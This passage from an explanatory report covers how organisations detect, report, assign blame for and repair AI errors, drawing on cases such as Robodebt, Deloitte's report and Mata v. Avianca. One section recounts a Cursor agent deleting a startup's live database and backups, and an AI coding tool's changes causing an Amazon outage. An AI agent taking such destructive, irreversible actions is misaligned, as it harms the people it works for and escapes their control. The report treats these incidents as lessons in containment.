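| The reason, including any fact the system lacked | It shows which kinds of override turn out well |
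| Who approved or refused the override | It shows whether the approval step blocks good overrides |
| The later outcome, or the result of a blind second decision | It shows whether the override helped |

Four reasons would cover most overrides: the data were wrong, a relevant fact was missing, the worker judged the same facts differently, or the decision involved an aim the system does not take into account. The first two suggest repairs to the system. Many overrides for the last reason mean that the system's output, even if accurate, does not address what the worker has to decide.

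A log of overrides alone is misleading because it omits the wrong recommendations that caseworkers accepted. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 60 of them wrong. Caseworkers override 50, and an audit finds that 30 of those overrides were right, a success rate of 60%. But caseworkers also accepted the other 30 wrong recommendations. Over-reliance is then 50% (30 of 60 wrong recommendations accepted), while under-reliance is about 2% (20 of 940 right ones rejected). The office can calculate these rates only if it audits accepted files as well.

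The log can also discourage overrides. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a form and a supervisor's signature, a caseworker with a quota has a reason to accept. A short list of reasons with one line for details keeps the extra work small. Requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances also makes the effort of accepting and overriding more equal.

Managers should look closely if overrides almost disappear while audits still find errors, jump after a notorious case, or nearly all go in one direction, or if workers give the same stock reason for most of them. A target for the override rate would not help, since the best and worst bail judges had much the same override rate.

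## Reporting the error and answering for it

A caseworker who corrects the misread £7,240 and moves on has fixed only one file. The office can look for the same error in other files only if the caseworker tells someone. Reporting the error takes time and can damage the caseworker's reputation.

### Why people repair errors quietly

Even workers who aren't afraid to report an error may stay silent because reporting takes time. A caseworker can correct a figure in seconds, but a report may take ten minutes, and there is still a quota to meet. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a human resources magazine, describes an employee who asks a public AI tool to draft a sensitive message about someone's performance. The draft includes a made-up detail of company policy. She notices, rewrites the message and tells no one. According to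 the piece, many employees assume that their leaders don't want to hear about small errors.

Others fear the consequences. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* covers a 2026 survey of 2,400 executives and employees by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Of the employees, 28% said they had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns.

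The gap is less stark than it looks. If 30% of employees are afraid, an executive who calls the staff "comfortable" could be describing the other 70%. Writer also has a commercial interest in showing that companies have poor control over their AI tools. But even a fearful minority matters if those employees work where the errors occur.

A worker may also keep quiet because a report would reveal that they had used AI at all. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to UNLEASH's summary, 57% of employees had concealed their use of AI, 66% had relied on its output without properly evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. If the figures for concealment and mistakes describe the same group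 of people, at least 13% of them, and possibly far more, had done both. The figures don't show how often people did these things or whether they hid the mistakes themselves.

The fear of revealing AI use depends on who chose the tool. In the benefits office, everyone knows that the eligibility system produces the recommendations, so a caseworker who reports a misread payslip reveals no hidden AI use. But a caseworker who pasted an applicant's letter into a public chatbot for a summary would have to admit doing so to report an error in it, and might also have to admit breaching data protection rules. Managers are therefore likely to hear much less about errors made by unofficial tools, which 16% of the employees in Writer's survey said they used despite an explicit ban.

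### What supervisors conclude from AI use

Workers have some reason to hide their AI use. In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly*, Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues examined how far supervisors trust employees who use AI. According to *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers first paid people to write a social media post by any method they liked and report how many minutes it took. A commercial detection tool then classified each post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised.

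In the first study, 392 full-time managers each learned how the tool had classified one worker's post, but did not see the post itself. Each manager had to either rely on the time the worker reported or pay to verify it. Managers earned $1.50 if they relied on an honest report, nothing if they relied on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 after the cost of verifying if they checked.

| What the manager learned about the post | Estimated chance of relying on the worker's report |
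|---|---|
| The worker wrote it | 68% |
| An AI model generated it | 24% |
| The worker copied it from someone else | 11% |

Despite these figures, managers may have thought that more than 24% of AI users were honest. If verifying pays $1.00 whatever it reveals, a manager who cares only about money should rely on a report when it is more than two-thirds likely to be honest (1.00/1.50). A manager who thinks one worker's report is 70% likely to be honest and another's 60% would rely on the first and check the second, so a modest difference in belief can produce a large difference in behaviour.

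The task may also have given managers a reason for suspicion, because a worker who generates a post with AI in a minute or two has more room to exaggerate the time spent. The managers were judging whether a stranger had reported hours honestly, with small sums at stake, and not the quality of the work or the worker's response to an error. A manager who has worked with someone for years has much more evidence to judge them by.

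Still, the penalty persisted among supervisors who used AI themselves, and it did not depend on the importance of the task. Only an explicit policy of encouraging AI use reduced it until it was no longer statistically significant, though some penalty may have remained. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) reports a similar loss of trust in people who disclosed their own AI use, across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants.

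None of these studies tested whether a trust penalty stops people from reporting errors. It probably does, since reporting an AI error usually also means admitting to having used AI. A manager who wants these reports should first say plainly which uses of AI are welcome.

### When workers hide the AI's part in a decision

Employees also conceal AI output from customers and colleagues. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, in which employees rarely passed on AI output unchanged. They reinterpreted, reshaped or hid it to protect their professional standing, and their choice depended largely on whom they had to convince.

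The fullest account comes from a large German bank between 2019 and 2025. An AI system decided on loans, and loan officers had to explain its decisions to customers but could not override them. The system supplied a few bullet points for each rejection, which sometimes made no sense to the officers. For example, it cited an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

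Officers were reluctant to admit their confusion, so they gave familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income thresholds because of inflation. These were not always the real reasons for the system's decisions. Customers often left confused because the explanation did not fit their finances. Several noticed the officers' uncertainty, and some moved to another bank.

By contrast, recruiters at a global consumer goods company, whom the researchers followed from 2018 to 2022, enthusiastically adopted an AI selection tool. One bank and one recruitment department cannot show how common either reaction is.

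Invented explanations can also hide AI failures. A customer who is told "unstable financial situation" can dispute it by producing payslips, but "stricter thresholds" gives them nothing to dispute. If the system had misread the customer's income, both the customer and the bank would have lost a chance to find out.

### Responsibility without authority

The loan officers answered for decisions that they could not change. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who later co-wrote the study of Sepsis Watch, named this kind of position after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile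 Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the automation's design had made the situation hard for them to understand.

A later case shows how hard it can be to divide blame fairly. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee meant to monitor the road was watching a video on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention, but also Uber's inadequate supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was not simply a scapegoat, because she had neglected her job, but people are known to be bad at monitoring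 automated systems.

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) studied the same problem in ordinary work. They interviewed 16 US workers for about an hour and a half each and watched them use their AI systems. The workers were six physicians, five bank employees and five people whose systems scheduled work, allocated resources or recommended decisions in hiring and marketing. The researchers sorted the systems into three roles by who decided and who had to answer for the result.

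| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker answers for | What makes an error hard to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** (healthcare) | The worker | Their own decision | The system may not show when its output is unreliable |
| **Arbiter** (lending) | The AI system | Explaining the decision to customers | The worker cannot see the reasons or add missing facts |
| **Manager** (scheduling, hiring and similar work) | The AI system sets the default | Any departure from the default | Errors may show up only as a pattern over many decisions |

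The bank employees had the least authority relative to what people expected of them. One had seen two customers in very similar situations get opposite decisions and could only apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters, where they judged from experience that the system had missed something important, but it gave them few ways to record the exception. Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI.

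Where the AI acted as a manager, workers could often go against its output but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." At a restaurant chain with automated scheduling, one of two crew members wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar. No single shift was clearly wrong, so his complaint would not have fit a form for reporting "the incorrect output."

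The interviews covered only 16 people, so they cannot show how common each position is. Each role also came mostly from one line of work, so some of the differences may reflect medicine versus banking rather than the kind of AI. The categories are most useful as a test to apply before a system goes live. If the eligibility system decides and the caseworker only explains the decision, the office should not treat the caseworker as the decision-maker.

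*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of a generative AI system for human resources questions, found that employees moved between the AI, older software, documents, colleagues and the HR department to get an answer. The paper argues that employees become responsible for accuracy by default if the company does not make clear which sources are authoritative and where to take a doubtful answer.

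*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that simply pairing an employee with an AI system can lead others to see that employee as the main person responsible, even when unwarranted. An employee who expects this has another reason not to report an error.

### Blame when the AI is called an employee

Some organisations now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the people who review an agent's work. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors work for a research institute of Boston Consulting Group. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents on its chart.

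In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors, either job descriptions or budgets. All three groups received the same documents, but the researchers told one group that they were drafted by an AI tool, another by an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the third by a human employee called Alex. The analysis covered 813 managers.

Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Differences appeared among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on a chart.

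| Outcome in that subgroup | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 (about 16% lower) |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | +22 points (44% higher) |
| Share of accountability given to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Share of accountability given to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged passages that really were errors, with recall, the share of errors that the manager flagged:

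F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The 16% fall is in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, although the press usually reports it as a fall in the number of errors found. Precision and recall both fell significantly. For example, a manager who flags eight passages in documents with ten errors, and is right about four of them, has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 0.44.

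The subgroup results are suggestive but far from settled. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, only about 60 of them were assigned to each label. The researchers also did not decide at random which organisations put AI on the chart. Those organisations were more often large and in technology or financial services, and their managers were keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own AI use did not produce the same pattern, but the organisations may differ in other ways. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a short summary for a business audience, gives the fall as 18% and presents the effects as if they applied to all the managers.

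Matthew Kropp of BCG described the extra requests for review as "passing the buck" in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). They may also have been a response to the experiment's incentives, which paid managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them for it if they had caught most. Managers who knew they had reviewed badly were right to ask. In a real office, the second reviewer would still have to find the time, and might assume that the first had been careful.

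The shift in blame matters because nobody can discipline or retrain ALEX-3 as they could a person. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin at their organisation. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. It would be better to ask who gave Kevin the task and who approved the result. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its work. That owner also needs the power to restrict or stop the agent, or they will be blamed for failures they could not control.

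### Who answers in law and professional practice

Courts have so far shown little interest in blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a customer who had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, but its answer linked to another page of the site that ruled this out.

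The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that the customer had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts and the sum was small, but the reasoning rests on the ordinary principle that an organisation is responsible for wrong information it gives the public, even when it does so through a machine.

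The same goes for paid professional work. Deloitte agreed to repay the Australian government the final instalment for a A$440,000 report after invented references were found in it.

Lawyers are more personally responsible because they sign what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He added that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done when the other side first questioned the decisions. Instead, the lawyers stood by the decisions, even after the court asked for copies.

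Court cases involving AI-invented material are now common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with such material, mostly false citations. It held more than 500 decisions by November 2025 and has continued to grow. Many of the people involved were representing themselves, and some courts gave only a warning, so the total is higher than the number of lawyers punished. The database also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

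Responsibility for an error can extend beyond the person who signed the work to the leaders of their organisation. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases of false citations together. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, in which 18 of the 45 citations did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to prosecution. It also told the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures against the problem, and said it would ask at future hearings whether they had.

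Suppliers' liability is less clear. Their contracts often limit what customers can recover from them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that screening software Workday supplied to many employers discriminated against him. A US federal judge ruled in 2024 that he could sue Workday as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the company had done anything wrong.

An applicant who loses benefits because of the misread payslip would normally appeal against the benefits office, not the caseworker. The office then decides whether to treat the error as a fault in the system, in the workload or in one person's conduct. The law lets the applicant hold the office responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the office makes this decision well. Some organisations also have a separate legal duty to arrange human oversight in advance.

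### Personal responsibility or blame-free reporting

A manager who wants careful checking has good reason to hold reviewers personally responsible. Wiles and colleagues cite accountability research which found that people examine evidence more thoroughly when they expect others to evaluate their judgement. Similarly, participants in the maze experiments accepted fewer wrong answers when they had more to lose from mistakes. In Lijo's model, a worker who loses little when an error gets through may have no reason to check at all.

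The same penalty discourages the worker from reporting an error that has already got through. A caseworker who finds last month's mistake can report it or hope that nobody notices. If only the penalties matter, reporting is the better choice when:

penalty for reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment

Suppose someone else has a 5% chance of finding the error, and discovery would cost the caseworker the equivalent of 100 hours' pay. The expected cost of staying silent is then five hours' pay. If reporting the error leads to a formal warning that the caseworker would give up ten hours' pay to avoid, the caseworker is better off staying silent, and the office will probably not learn of the error. Silent failures strengthen this incentive because they are less likely to be discovered. The office could raise the penalty for concealment, but an audit that raised the chance of discovery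 to 20% would discourage concealment more than most threats, and it would also find errors. Lowering the penalty for honest reports would cost the office even less.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has no power to punish anyone, whereas a caseworker's report usually goes to the manager who writes their appraisal.

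If blame-free reporting excused every reported error, a caseworker could sign every file unread and report whatever errors happened to surface. UNLEASH therefore distinguishes good-faith mistakes from fraud, deliberate misuse and repeated disregard of clear safeguards. This distinction doesn't settle the common case of somebody who skimmed a file because there were forty more to do.

The most workable arrangement is to hold people responsible for checking and to protect them when they report errors. The office can require caseworkers to compare the income with the payslips, give them enough time to do it, and audit whether they do. A caseworker who skips the check has failed in their duty even if the file happens to be correct, but one who checks, misses an error and later reports it has not. This avoids punishing people for bad luck and removes much of the reason to hide an error. No study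 has compared this arrangement with the alternatives for AI errors, so an office that adopts it should watch whether reports rise and whether audits find fewer errors.

The number of reports is easy to misread. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, a researcher in organisational behaviour, found that hospital units with better leadership and relationships had higher recorded rates of medication errors. Her explanation was that their staff were more willing to discuss mistakes. The study covered only eight units, but it shows why a target of "fewer AI errors reported" is dangerous. Managers should suspect that staff are keeping quiet if:

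- audits find errors of a kind that nobody has reported;
- AI use grows while reports stay flat or stop;
- most reports come from customers, or from one team;
- staff report crashes and error messages but never wrong content;
- reports dry up after a manager criticises someone who made one.

How managers respond to the first reports may matter most. UNLEASH points out that employees judge whether it is safe to report an error by what happens to the first few people who do. A manager should first thank the person, deal with any immediate harm and ask what happened before asking who was at fault.

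### What a usable error report contains

A good report lets someone who was not there find the output, confirm the error and judge whether other cases have the same problem. Reports should also cover near misses, which are errors that somebody caught before they did harm, because they reveal the same faults. The questions below build on a short form that UNLEASH proposes.

| Question | Example from the benefits office |
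|---|---|
| What was the task, and which tool and version did you use? | Income check on a new claim; eligibility system, March version |
| What did the system produce? | Monthly income of £7,240 and a recommendation to refuse; copy attached |
| What should it have produced, and how do you know? | £1,240, from the payslip on page 4 |
| How did you notice? | The income looked too high for a part-time job |
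| Did the output reach anyone or trigger anything? | No, the refusal letter had not gone out |
| What have you done about it? | Corrected the figure and approved the claim |
| Could other cases have the same problem? | Possibly; a colleague saw a similar figure on another scanned payslip |
| What would have made the error easier to catch? | Seeing the payslip next to the figure |

The fourth answer is easy to leave out, but it shows whether the office's checks worked. Here a caseworker caught the error on a hunch, so the same mistake could go unnoticed for an applicant with a full-time job. The seventh answer need only be a suspicion, since one caseworker can rarely tell a smudged scan from a systematic fault. Workers who deal with schedules or rankings also need to be able to report a pattern, such as the same person always getting the same station, without naming one wrong output.

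The reporting form should not ask who was to blame, because the person reporting often doesn't know and may answer to protect themselves or a colleague. Names should be used only for follow-up, and people who would otherwise say nothing should be able to report anonymously. Organisations should also provide a telephone number for urgent cases, such as a leak of personal data or a wrongful refusal that has already gone out.

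Caseworkers are more likely to use a report form if it is short. The software can fill in the file number, the version and the original output when the caseworker clicks "report", leaving a few short answers to type. For a minor error the caseworker has already fixed, the corrected figure and one line of explanation may be enough.

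## How organisations stop, replace or repair a failing system

Suppose the caseworker's report about the £7,240 payslip reaches the office manager, and a colleague has reported a similar figure from another scan. The manager has to contain the fault, find the past decisions it affected and tell the applicants concerned. The manager then has to decide whether to withdraw, restrict or keep the system, and also has to get the work done by other means, change the process and record the lesson. These steps overlap in practice, but the manager has to contain the fault immediately because every day of delay adds files that somebody will have to reopen.

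### Containing the fault

Switching the whole system off is the safest choice when nobody knows how far a fault extends, but it delays every applicant, including those whose files the system reads correctly. An organisation can leave the system running while someone investigates if the fault wastes time without harming anyone, such as muddled reasons. Here both wrong figures came from scanned payslips, so the office could hold only the refusals based on scans and decide those by hand. If a manual decision takes 20 extra minutes and prevents a wrongful refusal that would take up 600 minutes, the hold saves time when more than one in 30 of those refusals is wrong (20/600). Two misreadings are already known, so the manager should assume the rate is higher than that until a check shows otherwise.

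Before anyone changes the software, an organisation should save the wrong outputs, the inputs and the version number. Allegheny County could not later reproduce its faulty risk scores, which limited what anyone could learn from them.

An AI agent can do its damage before anyone reports it, so organisations need to set up ways to contain it beforehand. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had none in April 2026, when a Cursor agent deleted its live database and backups in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data.

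Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent's access token also had such broad permissions that a mistake in a test environment could affect the live one. PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand.

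A token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and a confirmation step might have let someone stop it. Separate backups would have made recovery much easier. Crane had an interest in spreading the blame to his suppliers, and a customer can also check what its agent's token allows and where its backups are before anything goes wrong.

Amazon added controls of this kind after a smaller incident. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role. A spokesperson told The Stack that the problem was access, not "AI autonomy", because an engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company then required a colleague's review for access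 to live systems. Its retail business, which held its own meeting about outages, now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers.

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage whether the fault lay with Kiro or with the engineer's role. Approval by a colleague is a weaker control, because reviewers miss silent failures and reviewing takes up the time of the most experienced staff. However, a reviewer can still catch a harmful change that an engineer is authorised to make, which permissions cannot prevent. If the same fault appears in work dated after the hold began, the containment has failed and the manager should widen it.

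### Finding the decisions the fault affected

Waiting for complaints takes the least work, but it misses many wrong decisions because many of the people who receive them never complain. Reopening every file is the most thorough way to find them, but it can take months. Searching the files for the conditions that produced the fault is usually a better balance between effort and thoroughness.

Suppose the misreadings began with the March version of the eligibility system. Since then the office has decided 6,000 claims. Of these, 900 relied on scanned payslips, and 120 of the 900 were refused. Caseworkers should reopen the 120 refusals first, because those applicants may be going without money, and then the other 780 claims with scanned payslips. They should also check a random sample of 200 of the remaining 5,100 claims, in case the fault also affects claims without scanned payslips. If they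 find no misread income in the sample, the office can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 1.5% of those 5,100 claims.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a costly example of an organisation correcting individual cases without fixing the systematic fault behind them. It was a rule-based automated system that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview from the royal commission that later investigated it. The system compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, often a whole year.

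The law, however, based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging would assign them an income of A$500 in every fortnight, as if they had hidden A$500 each time they claimed.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly set aside debts based on average earnings because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept using averages in the others. When one recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a ruling.

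Finding the other affected cases would not have been difficult. The department's own figures showed that by 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually had to repay about 381,000 people. Managers should look for the same pattern on a smaller scale, where staff settle each complaint quickly but nobody can say how many other files share its cause.

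### Telling the people affected

An early letter gives applicants time to appeal, but it may alarm people whose claims were decided correctly. Waiting until the office has checked every file avoids this, but some applicants may miss a deadline. The office can write at once to the 120 people whose claims it refused and hold the other letters until the check is finished.

Deloitte's report to the Australian government went wrong at this step as well as in the writing. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, reviewed the computer system behind the rules for penalising job seekers who fail to meet their obligations. Documents released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) show that on 22 August a journalist sent the department a welfare academic's concerns about the invented references. The department asked Deloitte for an answer that day and received a corrected report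 five weeks later, on 26 September.

Deloitte apologised for the errors immediately but did not tell DEWR what had caused them, according to a letter from the department's deputy secretary on 8 September. The firm had told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. A client needs to know the cause to work out what else to recheck. In this case, that was every citation and the legal summary, as well as the items on the academic's list.

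Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings. But the journalist also said in the query that the report had cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support a point about system design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A recommendation can be kept after a citation is removed, but only if someone checks that it had other support.

Readers of the public version were told even less. A notice on the department's website mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" (DEWR, 2025), but *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) found more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte's letter about the changes also listed a revised summary of a Federal Court case, one of the cases that ended Robodebt. Anyone who had relied on the old summary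 would not have known from the notice that it was wrong.

In its letter, the benefits office should tell the applicant what went wrong, which decision the error may have affected and what the office will do without being asked. The letter should also include a telephone number and any appeal deadline. The applicant should not have to prove the office's mistake. Under Robodebt, people had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

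### Withdrawing, restricting or keeping the system

The right choice depends on the kind of fault and on what would replace the system.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Withdraw** | Nobody can tell which outputs are wrong, the method is unlawful, or an error does harm that nobody can undo | The replacement is slower or makes more errors |
| **Restrict** | The fault affects a recognisable kind of case or action | Someone draws the boundary too narrowly |
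| **Keep, with extra checks** | Errors are easy to find and reverse, and the alternatives are worse | Reviewers miss errors, or the checks fade |

Suppose an audit of finished files finds errors in 1% of ordinary files and 8% of scanned ones when caseworkers use the system, and in 2% of both kinds when they work by hand. If a fifth of all files are scans, the overall error rate is 2.4% if the organisation keeps using the system for every file, 2% if it withdraws the system, and 1.2% if it uses the system only for ordinary files. A manager who looked only at the 8% might withdraw the system entirely, even though it lowers the error rate on ordinary files, which make up most of the caseload.

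Robodebt's averaging method had no basis in law, so no error rate, however low, could have justified keeping it. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that the method might not be consistent with the legislation. The department running the scheme paused it in January 2017 after heavy public criticism, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). But the pause was meant to improve recipients' experience of the system, and averaging continued after the scheme resumed.

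The scheme restarted after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that it met legal requirements. The royal commission found that officials had given the Ombudsman an untrue account of how the scheme had changed since the 2014 warning, and the anti-corruption commission found that one of them had done so intentionally. In August 2018 an outside law firm also concluded, in a draft opinion, that averaging was not permissible. The department that had commissioned the opinion did not have it finalised or act on it. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that they were unsound.

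The government had expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. Instead, it repaid A$746 million and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The settlement also allows up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

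A pause is useful only if the test for restarting checks for the fault that caused it. For the benefits office, one suitable condition would be that the system reads the income correctly on 352 scanned payslips in a row, the sample size from Lijo's example. The manager should set the condition before seeing the results and ask someone who is not responsible for the system's savings to judge them. If the office announces a restart date before anyone knows the cause, it is probably basing the decision on something other than safety.

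### Falling back to other means

While a system is off, an office can give the work to its own staff, bring in temporary workers, use an older system or let cases wait. Its own staff know the work but may already be busy. Temporary workers add capacity but need training and can be expensive. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department had to bring in many people on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms to handle enquiries.

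Organisations can also lose their fallback by cutting the staff who provide it. In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot that identified what callers needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. The Finance Sector Union's *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* says the bank credited the bot with reducing calls by 2,000 a week but gave no evidence for the figure.

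According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, staff instead saw calls increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", apologised to the staff and said it was reviewing its internal processes.

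At least part of the failure was the bank's forecast of how many people it would still need. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank did not say that the bot had given callers wrong answers. Both sides could have been right about the calls, since a bot can remove 2,000 simple enquiries a week while other demand grows by more.

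The bank could correct its mistake within weeks because it was still able to offer the 45 people their old jobs. If they had already left, it would have had to recruit and train replacements while calls were rising. An organisation that wants to reduce staff after introducing AI should first keep its existing staff working alongside the system through a busy period. When it measures the workload, it should include overtime and the calls that managers answer.

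### Changing the process and recording the lesson

The benefits office could get the supplier to fix how the system reads scans, show the payslip beside the extracted figure, allow more time per file or remind caseworkers to be careful. A software fix removes the error at its source, but it can take months and may introduce new faults. Showing the payslip beside the figure can help caseworkers catch errors that nobody has discovered yet. A reminder is quick and cheap but the weakest option. Whatever the office chooses, it should keep the misread payslips as a test set and run them through every new version.

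Adding a rule achieves little if the failure happened because staff ignored an existing one. Deloitte acknowledged that staff had not followed its existing policy on telling clients about its use of AI. Its chief executive also admitted in an apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's original value.

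Australia's Department of Finance has added clauses on AI to its standard documents for hiring consultants. Agencies can now refuse or consent to a supplier's use of AI. If they consent, the supplier may use only approved systems, and must check their output and keep detailed records. These clauses would make another undisclosed use of AI a clearer breach of contract. An agency would still have to discover it, by asking for the records or by looking up a sample of the citations, which takes a few minutes per reference.

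Organisations also need a route for warnings from the people who do the work. In January 2017 the head of the department running Robodebt emailed staff that the way it calculated debts had not changed. A front-line employee replied that the head was being misled, according to The Canberra Times. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and managers to respond. It also proposed setting up a system to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials, and publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.

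A record of the lesson should explain the fault and why the existing checks missed it, then name the change, the person responsible for it and a date for checking whether it worked. Until someone does that check, the organisation doesn't know whether the change fixed the fault. Amazon says it reviews incidents, whether or not they affected customers, through a process called Correction of Error (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, 2026). Reviewing minor incidents takes time but lets an organisation learn from faults before they cause serious damage.

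The four main cases differ greatly in how long the response took and what it cost.

| Case | Fault | Who noticed | Time to respond | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deloitte** | Invented references and errors in a legal summary | An outside academic | 5 weeks from the press query to a corrected report | A$97,587 refunded |
| **Commonwealth Bank** | Overestimate of how much work a voice bot would replace | Staff answering calls | Weeks from the announcement to the reversal | Overtime, and exit payments for those who still chose to leave |
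| **Robodebt** | Averaged income treated as proof of debt | Government lawyers, then staff, recipients and tribunal members | About 5 years from the first legal warning | A$746m repaid and about A$587m in compensation, besides the debts written off |
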